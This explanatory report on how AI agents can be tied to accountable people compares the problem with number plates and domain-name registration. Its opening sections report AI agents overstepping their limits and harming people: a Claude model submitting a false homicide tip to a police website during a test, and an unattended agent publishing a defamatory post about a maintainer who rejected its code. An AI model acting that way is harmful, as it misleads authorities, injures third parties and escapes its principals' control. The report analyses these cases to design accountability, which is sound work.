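# Tying AI agents to accountable people through technical standards

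## What it takes to trace an AI agent to a person who answers for it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages, filling in forms or buying goods, with little step-by-step human direction. Agents use the same websites as people, often through the same forms and kinds of account, and the service frequently cannot tell that it is dealing with an agent or who started it. To address this, companies, standards bodies and governments are designing identifiers for agents, signed proof that a person authorised an agent, and protocols under which websites refuse agents that nobody answers for. Number plates, domain name records, signed caller ID, website certificates and SIM card registration are earlier schemes that tie something acting at a distance to someone responsible for it, and people have found ways round each of them.

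### Two incidents of 2026

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and then perform them. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model filled in the tip form and indicated that it might have information about one of the murders. Part of the complaint in Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) is that the tip was presented as coming from a person. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then searched the website's records and found it. It had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved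 murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's call to 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted the tip.

Two days after that call, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists four kinds of misbehaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. It doesn't name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and wrote that it had notified every government agency involved.

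The other incident involved Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Willison (2026) recounts that in February an account named crabby-rathbun on GitHub, the site where programmers host and review code, submitted a small performance improvement for a task labelled as suitable for beginners. Matplotlib requires every contribution to have a human behind it who understands the change, so Shambaugh closed the submission. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, then searched the web for material about Shambaugh and published an 1,100-word post accusing the maintainer of prejudice and insecurity.

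Shambaugh described the incident the next day in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, give a written personality and leave to work largely unsupervised. It was already on hundreds of thousands of machines, and no central company could switch off a given agent. In a second post, Shambaugh reported that nobody had claimed the agent and wrote of "zero traceability" to whoever was behind it.

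Outsiders could establish the facts only slowly. By the following week, Shambaugh and a reader had assembled a timeline of the account's public activity, which The Shamblog published. It showed 59 hours of continuous work, with the attack appearing eight hours in. The agent kept running after the attack, and about six days later the operator wrote to Shambaugh without giving a name. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator described the project as a "social experiment".

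### Four links from an act to a consequence

The operator is whoever runs the agent's software. The principal is the person or organisation that is supposed to answer for what the agent does. Anthropic was both in Philadelphia, but the two can be different parties. If a travel firm runs booking agents on its own servers for its customers, the firm is the operator, and the customer whose trip the agent books may be the principal. An issuer is a body that checks a principal and hands out an identifier (a unique string that picks out one thing) or a credential (a digital record that the issuer has signed and that others can check). The relying party is the service that receives the credential, checks it and decides whether to let the agent act. GitHub and the police website could both have been relying parties if the agents had carried anything to check.

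Accountability then needs four links, in this order:

1. From the act to the agent. Somebody has to establish which agent, if any, sent the form or published the text.
2. From the agent to a recorded principal. An issuer must have written down who answers for the agent (the record is the binding), and the injured party or an authority must be able to reach it.
3. From the recorded principal to the person really in charge. The record may name a stand-in owner, a real person or company entered in place of the one who gives the orders.
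4. From that person to a consequence. Somebody must be able to make them stop, pay, or lose something they value.

If any link in the chain fails, the agent can't be traced to an accountable person. If each of the four links held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about two-thirds of the time.

In the matplotlib case, the acts could mostly be tied to an agent. The code request, the comments and the attack all came from one set of accounts, and round-the-clock activity at regular intervals suggested software. In The Shamblog's post about the operator's message, Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. The last possibility can't be dismissed, because an account that presents itself as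 an agent is weak evidence of one. Fortune (2026) reported that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened shortly before the incident, the security firm Wiz had found roughly 17,000 people controlling 1.5 million "agents", about 88 each, and no mechanism for telling an AI from a person with a script.

The trace failed at the link between the agent and a recorded principal, because the person attacked had no access to any such record. The operator had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, which kept the operator's personal data from the agent and, as a side effect, from everyone else. The companies supplying the AI models could not easily have provided the link either, because the operator switched between models from several providers and each provider saw only part of the agent's work. GitHub may have held sign-up details, but the details for a separate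 account made for an agent need not identify the operator.

The operator's message did little to fix this. Shambaugh had asked any claimant to prove control of the agent by sending him a unique key and then posting it from one of the agent's accounts, and had allowed them to stay anonymous. Passing that test would show that the writer controls the account now, but not who they are or what they were doing on the night of the attack. The operator uploaded a statement to the agent's blog, but Shambaugh described them as "anonymous and unverifiable" and noted that the statement, including the personality file attached to it, might be invented. The 20% odds of a directed attack therefore rest on circumstantial evidence, weighed against the word of someone with an obvious reason to play down their part.

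No principal was on record, so the question of whether the record named the right person did not arise. An operator this careful to keep the agent's accounts separate from their own could probably have given a different name had they been required to enter one. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the GitHub account became inactive, but the operator remained anonymous. Shambaugh had found a few clues to the person's location and background but did not publish them, for fear of a witch hunt.

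In the same days, the news site Ars Technica published a second machine-made falsehood about Shambaugh. Its article on the affair contained quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article and admitted the fabrication, the reporter apologised, and readers left more than 1,300 comments under the statement. Unlike the first falsehood, this one came from a publisher with a name and a reputation to lose, and readers knew whom to blame.

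The Philadelphia case failed differently. Every link was there, but only Anthropic could follow them. The company had run the test and could trace the form back to itself, while the police had the tip in their records for 81 days without knowing where it came from. The police publicly rebuked the company, and the company changed the model's training. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company's internal tests also lost web access. All these consequences depended on Anthropic's decision to report itself. Rathbun's operator waited six days to do the same, and then did so only partly.

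### What a digital signature proves

Most technical schemes for closing these gaps rely on digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that one party makes with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key.

Suppose Ana has an agent that orders train tickets, and the entire order is the number 4, for four tickets. Ana's public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3. Her secret key is 7. To sign the order, her software raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. It sends the railway the order, 4, and the signature, 16. The railway raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and finds a remainder of 4. That matches the order, so the signature is valid. If somebody changes the order to 5 on the way, the railway's calculation still gives 4, which doesn't match the order, so the railway rejects the message.

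The trick works because 3 and 7 undo each other. Raising any whole number to the 21st power (3 times 7) doesn't change its remainder when divided by 33. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 times 11 can work out the secret 7, so this key would protect nothing. Real keys of this type use numbers more than 600 digits long, which nobody knows how to split in any useful time. Real software also signs a short digest of the message, computed by a fixed formula, instead of the message itself.

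A valid signature, then, shows that something with access to the secret key signed this exact message. People regularly read more into it, such as that the message is honest. If Claude's tip had carried a valid signature made with a key known to be Anthropic's, the tip would have been just as false, but the police would have known in July whom to contact.

The other is identity, because nothing in the numbers 33 and 3 refers to Ana. The railway connects them with her only because an issuer has vouched for the connection in a credential, which is a kind of attestation (a signed statement that vouches for a fact about someone else). If the issuer checked her papers carelessly, or if Ana lent her name to a friend for a fee, the railway's calculation still gives 4. It also gives 4 if a thief has copied the key, or if an agent uses the key to sign orders Ana has never seen. Cryptography can connect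 a message to a key very strongly, but connecting the key to a person is clerical work, and its reliability depends on whoever did it.

### Identification, authorisation and accountability

Designers of agent schemes tend to conflate identification, authorisation and accountability, which were distinct in the two incidents. Identification establishes which agent this is and who its recorded principal is. Authorisation establishes whether the principal permitted the act. Accountability means that somebody bears the consequences, whether or not they permitted the act.

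Anthropic never authorised Claude's tip to the police and says Claude should not have submitted the form, but the company still answered for the tip. The matplotlib case is harder because the operator gave the agent such wide permission. They had told it to blog frequently about its work, and when it reported a comment from a maintainer, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". They deny ordering an attack or reading the post before it appeared. A formal delegation, meaning a grant of limited authority recorded so that others can check it, would probably have permitted blog posts, so a machine checking the attack against it would have let the attack through. Software can readily check whether an agent has permission to post, or to spend up to a certain sum. Deciding whether a particular post is defamatory takes a different kind of judgment, and someone has to answer for the post afterwards.

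### Standards and laws

A technical standard is a published specification that lets systems built by different people work together. Services that follow the standard enforce it by rejecting messages that are in the wrong form or lack a valid credential, so the sender has to comply or do without the service. This can stop an act before it happens, without anyone learning who the sender is. Courts and regulators enforce a law by imposing fines, damages or prison on someone who has broken it. These sanctions usually come after the act and require a defendant, which is why some people argue that only attribution to a named person can support a legal remedy.

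Matplotlib's rule about human contributors is a project policy, not a technical standard, but it works by refusing contributions and shows the limits of that approach. Shambaugh applied the rule and kept the code out, but the agent then published its attack on its own website, where nobody was checking anything. Refusal protects the services that use it, and each has to weigh that protection against the business it turns away. A legal order, by contrast, applies to a person whichever website they use, at least within the court's territory, provided somebody can find them.

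Technical standards and law can also work together, since a legislature can require services to apply a standard. People disagree about how much a standard achieves without that requirement. Shambaugh asked for identification of AI agents, traceable ownership, liability for operators, and a duty on platforms to enforce the rules. Engineers can write a specification for the first two, but liability requires a legislature or a court, as does imposing a duty on platforms that would rather not check.

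## Vehicle registration and number plates

Early cars raised the same problem, because a driver could hit someone and drive away before being identified. Britain has required registration numbers on cars since 1904, and most countries now have a similar system.

The manufacturer stamps a vehicle identification number (VIN), usually 17 characters long, into the body of each car at the factory. No two cars should share one. A government agency then assigns a registration number for the plates and keeps a register that connects the VIN, the plate number and a person. In the United Kingdom, the agency is the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA), and the person is the registered keeper, who need not be the car's legal owner.

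A roadside camera can usually identify a car's plate but not its driver, so the law makes the registered keeper pay or point to someone else. The authorities then don't have to find the driver themselves. When a camera in England catches a speeding car, the police write to the keeper, who must name the driver and commits an offence by refusing. For parking, bus lanes and road charges, the keeper generally owes the penalty whoever drove, with exceptions such as theft. According to the Environment and Traffic Adjudicators, who hear appeals in London, the authority in a parking case usually sends a notice to the keeper, who can challenge it and can appeal to an independent adjudicator only after the authority rejects the challenge. New York similarly fines the car's owner when a speed camera catches the car.

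The scheme can also rely on the car itself, a single heavy object that is of little use unless it is driven in public. An officer can stop it, compare the VIN with the plate and have it towed. Towing works even when the register is wrong, because whoever controls the car loses it.

### Unreadable, false and copied plates

The Department for Transport's September 2026 press release, *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team*, lists several forms of illegal plate: cloned plates, which carry the number of another, legitimate vehicle; "ghost" plates, which cameras cannot read; and missing plates.

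New York City has unusually good figures on unreadable plates because its speed cameras record a speeding car even when nobody can tell whose it is. In the first half of 2023, 22% of speeding vehicles caught on camera were not ticketed for this reason, according to Streetsblog NYC's *The Speeding Situation in New York City Is Even Worse* (2026). The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera Program* estimates that missing, temporary and obscured plates cost the city $108 million in fines over the whole year. Both figures cover only speeding cars, whose drivers are presumably the most likely to hide their plates. The Manhattan Borough President's *Ghost Car Governance* puts the unreadable share at just over 5% a month across all the city's speed cameras, red-light cameras and toll points.

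Britain's police cameras read about 100 million plates a day. In Autocar's *Number plate "wild west" in UK as 750k cars 'disappear' every year*, the head of a joint police and government operation says that 1% to 2% of those reads are unreadable or incomplete, and that only some of these are deliberate. In December 2025, a group of MPs found that as many as one vehicle in fifteen may carry a modified, non-compliant plate, according to RAC's *Parliamentary group uncovers widespread number plate illegality, putting national security at risk*. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because a non-compliant plate may still be legible. The RAC, a motoring organisation, paid for the MPs' inquiry together with the plate manufacturers' association and the Motor Insurers' Bureau, as the plate dealer Regtransfers notes.

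People can count unreadable plates, but they can't detect a legible plate on the wrong car until they compare the car with the register. Investigators for New York's City Council did this on streets known for out-of-state plates, and Streetsblog NYC (2025) reports that nearly a fifth of the 768 out-of-state cars they observed had plates that were not registered to those cars. The investigators chose those streets because they expected trouble there, so the citywide rate is probably lower.

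Plate copying in Britain is usually measured by the number of complaints. BVRLA, the trade body for vehicle rental, gives 7,430 reports of suspected cloning in 2021 and 11,395 in 2025. In the Sentinel's *Car cloning of plates 'is on the rise'* (2025), the transport minister explains that these reports come from members of the public who contact the DVLA about letters, fines or penalties for the use of a vehicle that they "do not recognise or accept responsibility for". Some of these will be clerical errors. Even if all 11,395 reports involved copied plates, that would be roughly one for every 3,700 of the 42.4 million licensed vehicles in the Department for Transport's *Vehicle licensing statistics* (2026).

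Complaints to the DVLA leave out many cases of cloning, though. *The number plate cloning crimewave you can't avoid* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that authorities in London alone cancelled 36,794 fines because of cloning in 2023, up from 22,450 in 2021. The rise may partly reflect wider enforcement as well as more crime. One copied plate can produce dozens of fines, and London extended its emissions charge to every borough in August 2023, so drivers had more charges to evade and were more likely to be caught on camera. Transport for London (TfL), which runs the charge, told MoneySuperMarket that cloning accounts for fewer than 0.5% of its penalties, but that figure covers only cases in which the keeper proved the plate had been cloned.

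### Registers that lead to the wrong person

In Texas, the problem was temporary tags, the paper plates that dealers gave buyers to use until permanent ones arrived. Paper is easy to forge, but many of the fraudulent tags came from the state's own system. The Texas Tribune (2022) reported that sellers posed as car dealers, entered false information and generated hundreds of thousands of tags, which they sold across the United States. Such a tag could be issued by the state's system and still not be traceable to anyone, because the state had not vetted dealers carefully enough. Officials estimated that there were 1.8 million fraudulent paper plates on Texas roads in 2021, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas says goodbye to temporary paper license plates in July*. An analysis prepared for the Texas Legislature cites press reports of a black market worth more than $200 million. In New York, the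 New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander’s Audit Finds Speed Cameras Reduce Speeding & Crashes* (2024) lists temporary plates among the ways drivers were avoiding camera fines.

Montana's vehicle register can be accurate and still give little help to someone looking for a driver. The state has no general sales tax, so people elsewhere set up Montana companies solely to own their cars. One firm forms the company and registers the car for a starting fee of $1,049 (Colorado Politics, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Got Montana Plates?* found that Montana had more than 2.3 million registered vehicles but only 879,000 licensed drivers in 2023. Bloomberg Tax's *More States Cracking Down on Tax Losses From Montana LLCs* (2026) estimates that over 600,000 Montana-registered vehicles are probably in use in other states. Most of these owners want to save tax rather than hide, but an officer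 who looks up the plate still finds a Montana company instead of a person in another state.

Other states have begun to disregard the company. Utah passed SB52, a law against the practice. In Montana Public Radio's *Utah is cracking down on scofflaws using the Montana car registration loophole* (2026), a Utah tax official calls the idea that such a car is a resident of Montana "nonsense". Illinois now lets its tax authorities look through the company to the person behind it. Bloomberg Law's *California Finds 1,500 Vehicles Linked to Montana Tax Shelters* reports that California had collected $1.9 million since June 2023 on 71 vehicles improperly registered in other states. That is a large sum per car, about $27,000, but the number of cars is tiny, and investigators have to build a case about each one.

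Some vehicles registered in the United Kingdom have no traceable keeper. In October 2025 a transport minister told Parliament, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Motor Vehicles* (2025), that the DVLA's database held 52,898,866 vehicles, of which 49,270,958 had a keeper whom the agency could contact and trace. About 2,889,000 of the rest were in the motor trade, where a vehicle can legitimately have no keeper. That leaves some 739,000 vehicles, or 1.4% of the database, that were outside the trade and had no traceable keeper. The British Parking Association also found 18,260 vehicles registered to the DVLA's own office in Swansea, according to Autocar.

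"Traceable" here means traceable from the agency's records, which may be out of date. Keepers must report a sale, but the minister had no figure for how many fail to do so. The 93% with a traceable keeper is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often the register identifies the right person.

### Eleven penalties for one copied plate

In the summer of 2021, someone was driving around Birmingham with a copy of another man's number plate. *Birmingham City Council (22 007 269)* (2023), a ruling by the Local Government Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against councils, calls the man Mr X. Between late June and the end of July, the council recorded eleven trips by a car with his number into its clean air zone, where drivers of more polluting vehicles must pay a daily charge. Nobody had paid, so the council issued eleven penalties in his name.

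Mr X told the council's parking team at the end of July that someone had cloned his plate. He appealed to a tribunal, got one penalty cancelled, and assumed the council would cancel the others. But the council treated each penalty as a separate case and sent bailiffs to collect. One came to the house and warned that they might seize Mr X's car, even though a different car had incurred the penalties. In April 2022 the council replied that it had received no evidence of cloning, that he should have supplied police incident numbers and photographs, and that he was now too late.

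In August 2022, thirteen months after the first warning, Mr X sent photographs of his car and the council cancelled the remaining ten penalties. The ombudsman found that the council had also given wrong advice, because the regulations required it to cancel a penalty at any stage if it had compelling reasons. The council had offered £100 in compensation but later agreed to pay £500.

In each of these disputes, the keeper has to show that the photographed car is not theirs, even though it matches the records. Newham Council, in *Disputing a PCN on a cloned or stolen vehicle*, asks for a police reference and colour photographs from every angle. Lawrence, whose Volkswagen Golf had a double, spent evenings comparing camera images and found that the other car had no sunroof and different wheel trims. Where the camera was in a dim tunnel and only a blurred plate was visible, there was nothing to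 compare. In POPLA's *Cloned plates*, a parking appeals service rejected a similar claim because the photographed car matched the keeper's make and model, and the keeper pointed out no differences and gave no proof of a police report. The rejection may have been right, since anyone caught by a camera has a reason to blame a clone.

Even strong evidence that a car was elsewhere may not get a penalty cancelled at first. In the Local Government Ombudsman's *Transport for London (25 024 772)* (2026), a keeper said she had sent TfL evidence that her car was hundreds of miles away. TfL refused to cancel the penalty and pursued it as a debt, but did not contest the case once it reached the tribunal. Another keeper made no progress until an MP intervened. Keepers can also receive wrongful penalties when no plate has been cloned. The Local Government Ombudsman's *Transport for London (25 023 154)*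 (2026) concerns a man who kept receiving penalties for someone else's vehicle, probably because cameras misread particular letters on its plate.

Cancelling a penalty clears the innocent keeper but doesn't identify the driver, who can keep using the cloned plate. If the keeper reports the clone and police flag the number, officers may stop the genuine car. This happened repeatedly to a teacher trainer in Torquay whom Lawrence interviewed, and she began keeping the crime reference in the glove box.

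### What reduced evasion

New York has the clearest measured improvement. Streetsblog NYC reports that newer cameras helped cut the share of unreadable plates from about 22% in July 2024 to under 14% in December 2025. The state also held more than 100 unannounced stings at bridges and tunnels over two years, which caught thousands of cars and reduced the rate of unreadable plates by 20%. The camera figure could improve without any driver changing behaviour, because a better camera can read a dirty or bent plate. It also reads a copied plate as well as a genuine one. Gothamist reports that the unreadable share on the city's bus-mounted cameras rose from about 7% in 2024 to 17% in early 2026, partly because of dirty lenses and bad weather.

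Since 1 July 2025, Texas dealers have issued metal plates at the time of sale, as Texas DMV's *House Bill 718* explains. CBS News reports that the state delayed the change until then so that it could build a system for distributing and tracking the plates. Texas DMV's *DMV HB 718 Operations and Procedures* (2025) records 1,375 reviews of dealers by 24 October, covering stock and secure storage. These reviews are relevant to the earlier problem of false dealers, which metal plates alone would not address.

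Before the law took effect, a regional transport planner told CBS News that "maybe we are going from one problem to another". Some of that has happened. In FOX 26 Houston's *Texas 'Ghost Car' crackdown*, the Houston-area constable Alan Rosen calls metal plates a "game changer" but says he sees more stolen ones on other cars. FOX 26 Houston's *Texas got rid of paper tags* describes replicas stuck over stolen plates. Fraud has probably become harder and smaller in scale, because a thief must now take a physical plate, whereas a fake dealer could generate paper tags in bulk. However, the evidence is officers' impressions rather than a count.

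Texas also paid for thousands of Flock plate-reading cameras with a $1 rise in a car insurance fee, meant to combat catalytic converter theft (Runnels and Ford, 2026, *How a $1 Texas insurance fee funded thousands of Flock cameras*). In September 2026 the governor ordered the transport department to stop issuing permits for plate readers on state roads (Runnels, 2026, *Texas freezes installation of Flock cameras on state roads*). These cameras are good at finding a car whose number is already on a wanted list. But a copied plate carries a law-abiding keeper's number, which is not on the list until that keeper complains or software detects the same number in two distant places at once.

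Britain has done less to control the supply of plates. The MP Sarah Coombes told Autocar that more than 34,000 businesses are allowed to make them under a system designed for a few thousand. Penalties are also low. A court can impose a fine of up to £1,000 for an incorrectly displayed plate, but Coombes puts the usual fine at £100. That is less than the £180 penalty for a single unpaid trip through the tunnel that Lawrence's double kept using.

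A bill before New York's legislature would put an encrypted radio chip in every registration sticker. Anyone can read and copy an ordinary plate number, but a well-designed chip could hold a secret key and use it to prove its identity, as a digital signature does. Streetsblog NYC thinks this bill alone could stop drivers from evading cameras. That seems optimistic, because a driver could still remove the sticker, and someone would then have to stop the car.

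Better identification also wouldn't do much about drivers who don't mind being identified. One Audi in Brooklyn has received more than $63,000 in speeding and red-light tickets since 2023, and was still on the road in March 2026, even though cameras read its plate without difficulty. Another New York bill would require speed limiters in the cars of the worst offenders.

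## Domain name registration and WHOIS

For websites, the nearest equivalent to the DVLA's register of cars is the registration of domain names, the addresses such as example.com that people type to reach a site. No national agency could keep a register of websites, because someone in one country can run a site from a server in a second and defraud a visitor in a third. For .com, .org and other endings that belong to no country, the duty to record who holds a name comes from a chain of private contracts and has little basis in statute.

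ICANN (the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers), a non-profit founded in California in 1998, is at the top of the chain. It contracts with one registry for each ending, such as Verisign for .com, and accredits registrars, such as GoDaddy, which sell names to the public. The customer, or registrant, accepts the registrar's terms and promises to supply accurate contact details. ICANN can take away a registrar's accreditation, and the registrar can suspend a registrant's name, but ICANN has no contract with the registrant. A fraud victim usually has no contract with any of them. Country endings such as .de and .dk follow local rules.

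A registrar or registry can suspend a domain name without knowing who holds it. It removes the name from the system that directs browsers to the site, and the name stops working. But the holder can register a new one, sometimes for less than a dollar.

WHOIS was a public directory where anyone could look up a domain name and see who had registered it and how to reach them. *Accuracy in contact information for website registrations* explains that registries and registrars each held their own records, so WHOIS was never one central database. A full record gave an email address, a telephone number and a postal address for each of three contacts (the registrant, an administrator and a technician).

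### What researchers found in the public record

For *Internet Management* (2005), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) checked the WHOIS records of 300 randomly chosen domain names from each of .com, .net and .org. It counted details as false only if they were obviously and intentionally so. About 5% of names had at least one false detail, and 8.65% had something either false or missing. These figures are minimums, because an invented but plausible address would have passed. The GAO reported 45 names with false details to ICANN and checked them again after 30 days. Eleven registrants had supplied details that no longer looked false, one name was gone, and 33 records still had the false details.

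ICANN then commissioned a more demanding study from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The *Study of the Accuracy of WHOIS Registrant Contact Information* (2010) covers 1,419 domain names across five endings, with registrants in 16 countries. The researchers checked whether the post office could deliver to the address, whether any source other than WHOIS linked the registrant to the address, and whether the registrant, once reached by telephone, confirmed holding the domain and agreed that the details were right. They looked up the telephone numbers independently of WHOIS.

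Only 23% of records fully passed all three tests. The share rose to 46% when NORC overlooked small errors and accepted finding the registrant as enough to link the name to the address. About 8% failed every test.

NORC's press release, *Authoritative Study of Domain Name Data Accuracy Released* (2010), calls that 8% "patently false", which is too strong. The study's tables put patently false names at 0.6% and patently false addresses at 0.7%. An honest registrant with a mistyped address and an unlisted telephone number could also have failed every test. The release's claim that about 75% of records "eventually led back to the registrant" probably refers to the 1,068 records that NORC followed up individually. The researchers found what they believed was a current telephone number for 797 of these (75%), but they spoke to only 529 registrants, none of whom denied having registered the domain.

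Many of the errors came from carelessness. The most common was failing to update the record after a move, and one woman had entered the address of the person whose computer she was using. More than a fifth of the registrants interviewed had never heard of WHOIS. Other registrants were hiding, including one who gave the address 1 Mucky Road, Mucksville. The rules made this easy, since registrants could give a post office box as their address and arguably initials as their name, and nobody had to prove their identity. NORC observed that dishonest registrants had little need to steal an identity because they could so easily invent one. It suggested matching the registrant's details to the credit card used for payment, but acknowledged that thieves could pay with stolen cards.

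### Working contact details and verified identities

ICANN began measuring WHOIS accuracy regularly in 2015. According to ICANN's *WHOIS Accuracy Reporting System (ARS) Project Information*, each half-yearly cycle started with a sample of up to 200,000 records and tested 10,000 to 12,000 of them. Contractors sent emails and called telephone numbers to see whether they worked. They used a database to check postal addresses and did not send any mail.

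In the results published in December 2017, 98% of records had at least one working email address or telephone number, but only 63% passed the checks on all nine contact details. By the last cycle, in June 2018, the share passing all nine had fallen to 56%. Between the first cycle and the last, the share of records whose telephone numbers all worked fell from 74% to 60%.

Even the 98% figure doesn't measure whether registrants were who they claimed to be, because an email address passed if the message didn't bounce. Anyone can open a working mailbox under a false name in a few minutes. If the registrar also makes the customer click on a link, it learns that somebody reads the mailbox. That person can still stop responding at any time, and a fraudster may do so once the money arrives.

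ICANN planned a third phase that would check identity, but it never took place. The project page still marks it "TBD" and says that ICANN would first have to consult on whether and how to do it. ICANN paused the whole programme after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, and has not collected accuracy data since. GAC's *Registration Data Issues*, a briefing for the committee through which governments advise ICANN, reports that ICANN concluded in October 2023 that it had no reason strong enough to outweigh registrants' privacy and justify demanding their records for accuracy checks. The briefing also reports that in August 2025 the council that makes policy for generic domain endings voted to end its accuracy team's work, which had been on hold since 2022.

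The reporting system led to some enforcement. ICANN's compliance staff opened 4,681 cases from the cycle published in June 2017. More than half closed before the staff sent the registrar a notice, often because the record had already changed. Of the 2,012 that went further, almost 70% ended with the domain suspended and 16% with new details in the record. ICANN also sent breach notices to four registrars over cases from the first cycle, and one of them lost its accreditation. Enforcing the contracts could therefore get a domain with a bad record suspended, but it was much less effective for finding out who had been using the domain.

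### Proxy services and the 2018 redaction

Registrants could also keep personal details out of WHOIS without lying. A privacy service leaves the customer's name in the record but substitutes its own contact details. A proxy service registers the domain in its own name and lets the customer use it. It is a stand-in owner, like the Montana companies that hold title to other people's cars, but it acts openly and usually knows at least how its customer pays.

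NORC found that services of this kind already accounted for about 15% of names in its sample. They also had the highest share of fully accurate records, since a proxy company has no reason to conceal its own name and address. A study that counts such records as accurate can therefore report better accuracy because more registrants have hidden their identities.

Proxy services have since become common, and according to the GAC briefing, many leading registrars now provide them by default. Recommendations for accrediting proxy services date from 2015, but ICANN suspended the work in 2018 and did not reconvene the team responsible until 2024. In early 2026 the team was still choosing between models, including one without accreditation. Its timetable called for public comment on draft rules by December 2026.

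The larger change came in May 2018, when ICANN responded to the GDPR's restrictions on publishing personal data with a temporary rule that let registrars remove such data from public WHOIS results. The redaction went further than the law required. The GDPR protects individuals, not companies, but ICANN decided not to make registrars treat the two differently. Some registrars also mask the details of customers outside Europe. The registrar still holds the contact details, but a member of the public who looks up a domain name will often learn little more than which registrar sold it and when.

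Registrants had good reasons to want this. NORC compared WHOIS to a telephone directory that didn't allow unlisted numbers. It noted that some people who had given partial or obscured details still took the researchers' calls, so they were not trying to escape responsibility altogether. A blogger who works from home may be willing to answer to a court but not to every angry reader. Shambaugh had a similar worry when he withheld clues about the operator of the agent that attacked him. Agent identifiers also create privacy problems, which a later section covers.

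Investigators reply that hidden and unverified records also protect criminals. One respondent to a Dutch government consultation on Internetconsultatie.nl argues that accurate, verified data is crucial to investigating cybercrime and also prevents it, because people behave differently when they can be held to account. In the GAC briefing, governments also complain that without a central system, police have to approach each registrar separately.

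The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because registrants mostly fear publication, while the police mostly want reliable access. A record that is closed to the public but open to people with a good reason to see it would largely satisfy both, and might be more accurate. The GAO described a protocol for such tiered access in 2005 and expected it to encourage people to give their true details.

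### Asking to see a hidden record

On 28 January 2025, the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP) replaced WHOIS as the official source of registration data for generic top-level domains (ICANN, 2025). RDAP returns records in a standard format and allows a registrar to show different amounts of information to different people, but Mondaq's *From WHOIS to RDAP* notes that registrars do not yet use this tiered access as a standard feature. A month before the changeover, ICANN (2024) warned registries and registrars that conformance with the RDAP specifications was "still very low".

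RDAP can deliver a full record to a police officer and a redacted one to everybody else. In practice, the registrar first has to confirm that the person asking is a police officer and decide whether the reason is good enough.

ICANN tested a central request form, the Registration Data Request Service, from November 2023 to November 2025. ICANN (2026) reports that users looked up more than 40,400 domain names but submitted only about 3,700 requests for hidden data. Participating registrars approved 26% of the requests in full, fewer than a thousand in two years, and denied 55%. The rest were partly approved or concerned data that was already public. Some of the denials were surely right, since registrars have to protect their customers from people who ask for bad reasons. About a third of the requests concerned intellectual property, and only 16% came from law enforcement.

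Registrars could also decline to take part. Participating registrars covered 60% of domain names at the peak in February 2025 and 46% at the end. Even a successful request could reveal only a proxy service's details, not its customer's.

The Business Constituency, which represents business users within ICANN, complains in its *BC Comment on RDRS Policy Alignment Analysis* (2025) that the service had no way to authenticate the police or anyone else with a legitimate request. Registrars also dislike this because, as the domain name wholesaler OpenSRS points out, they must do all the work of checking who is asking. But they disagree with the business users about whether participation should be mandatory and who should pay. In an earlier post, OpenSRS argues that participation should remain voluntary and that requesters should pay for the system, because otherwise the cost would ultimately fall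 on registrants.

In May 2026 ICANN published a rule giving registrars 24 hours to answer urgent requests, those involving an imminent threat to life, serious injury, critical infrastructure or child exploitation. The rule has no start date because it depends on a way of authenticating the police that does not exist yet. ICANN's own security advisers had objected to an earlier draft, also based on a 24-hour deadline, arguing that people expect a response within minutes in such situations.

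The policy council approved 18 recommendations for a permanent system in 2020, but ICANN's board declined to adopt them in March 2026. Sinha (2026), writing as chair of the board, asks for a new version in which every registrar must take part, police can authenticate themselves, and registrars have deadlines for urgent requests. Sinha also wants it to cover names held through registrars' own proxy services. A team has until February 2027 to propose changes, and the trial service will continue until late 2027.

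### Where abusers register their names

If registrars differ in how much they check, dishonest customers can choose the ones that check least. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by ICANN, examined how much registrars' checks differ. The researchers collected addresses of phishing sites, which imitate a bank or other trusted organisation to steal passwords, from three blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. After excluding legitimate sites that criminals had hacked, they had 14,474 domain names that phishers had registered themselves, through 31 registrars. They then tried opening accounts with registrars to see what checks they faced.

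Few of the 31 registrars checked much. Twenty-six sent an email to confirm the customer's address, but only six tested whether the telephone number worked. Only two blocked an attempt to buy a name such as facebook-login-page. Another registrar's site suggested that facebook-login-page.company would suit "a secure and official login page for Facebook users".

The researchers then used regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to relate the number of phishing names at each combination of registrar and ending to the discounts, features and restrictions there. Each dollar of discount was associated with 49% more phishing names. Registrars that let customers open accounts or register names automatically with software had about five times as many as other registrars. Registrars that verified an email address or telephone number before the sale had 70% fewer,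 and restrictions such as identity checks were associated with 63% fewer.

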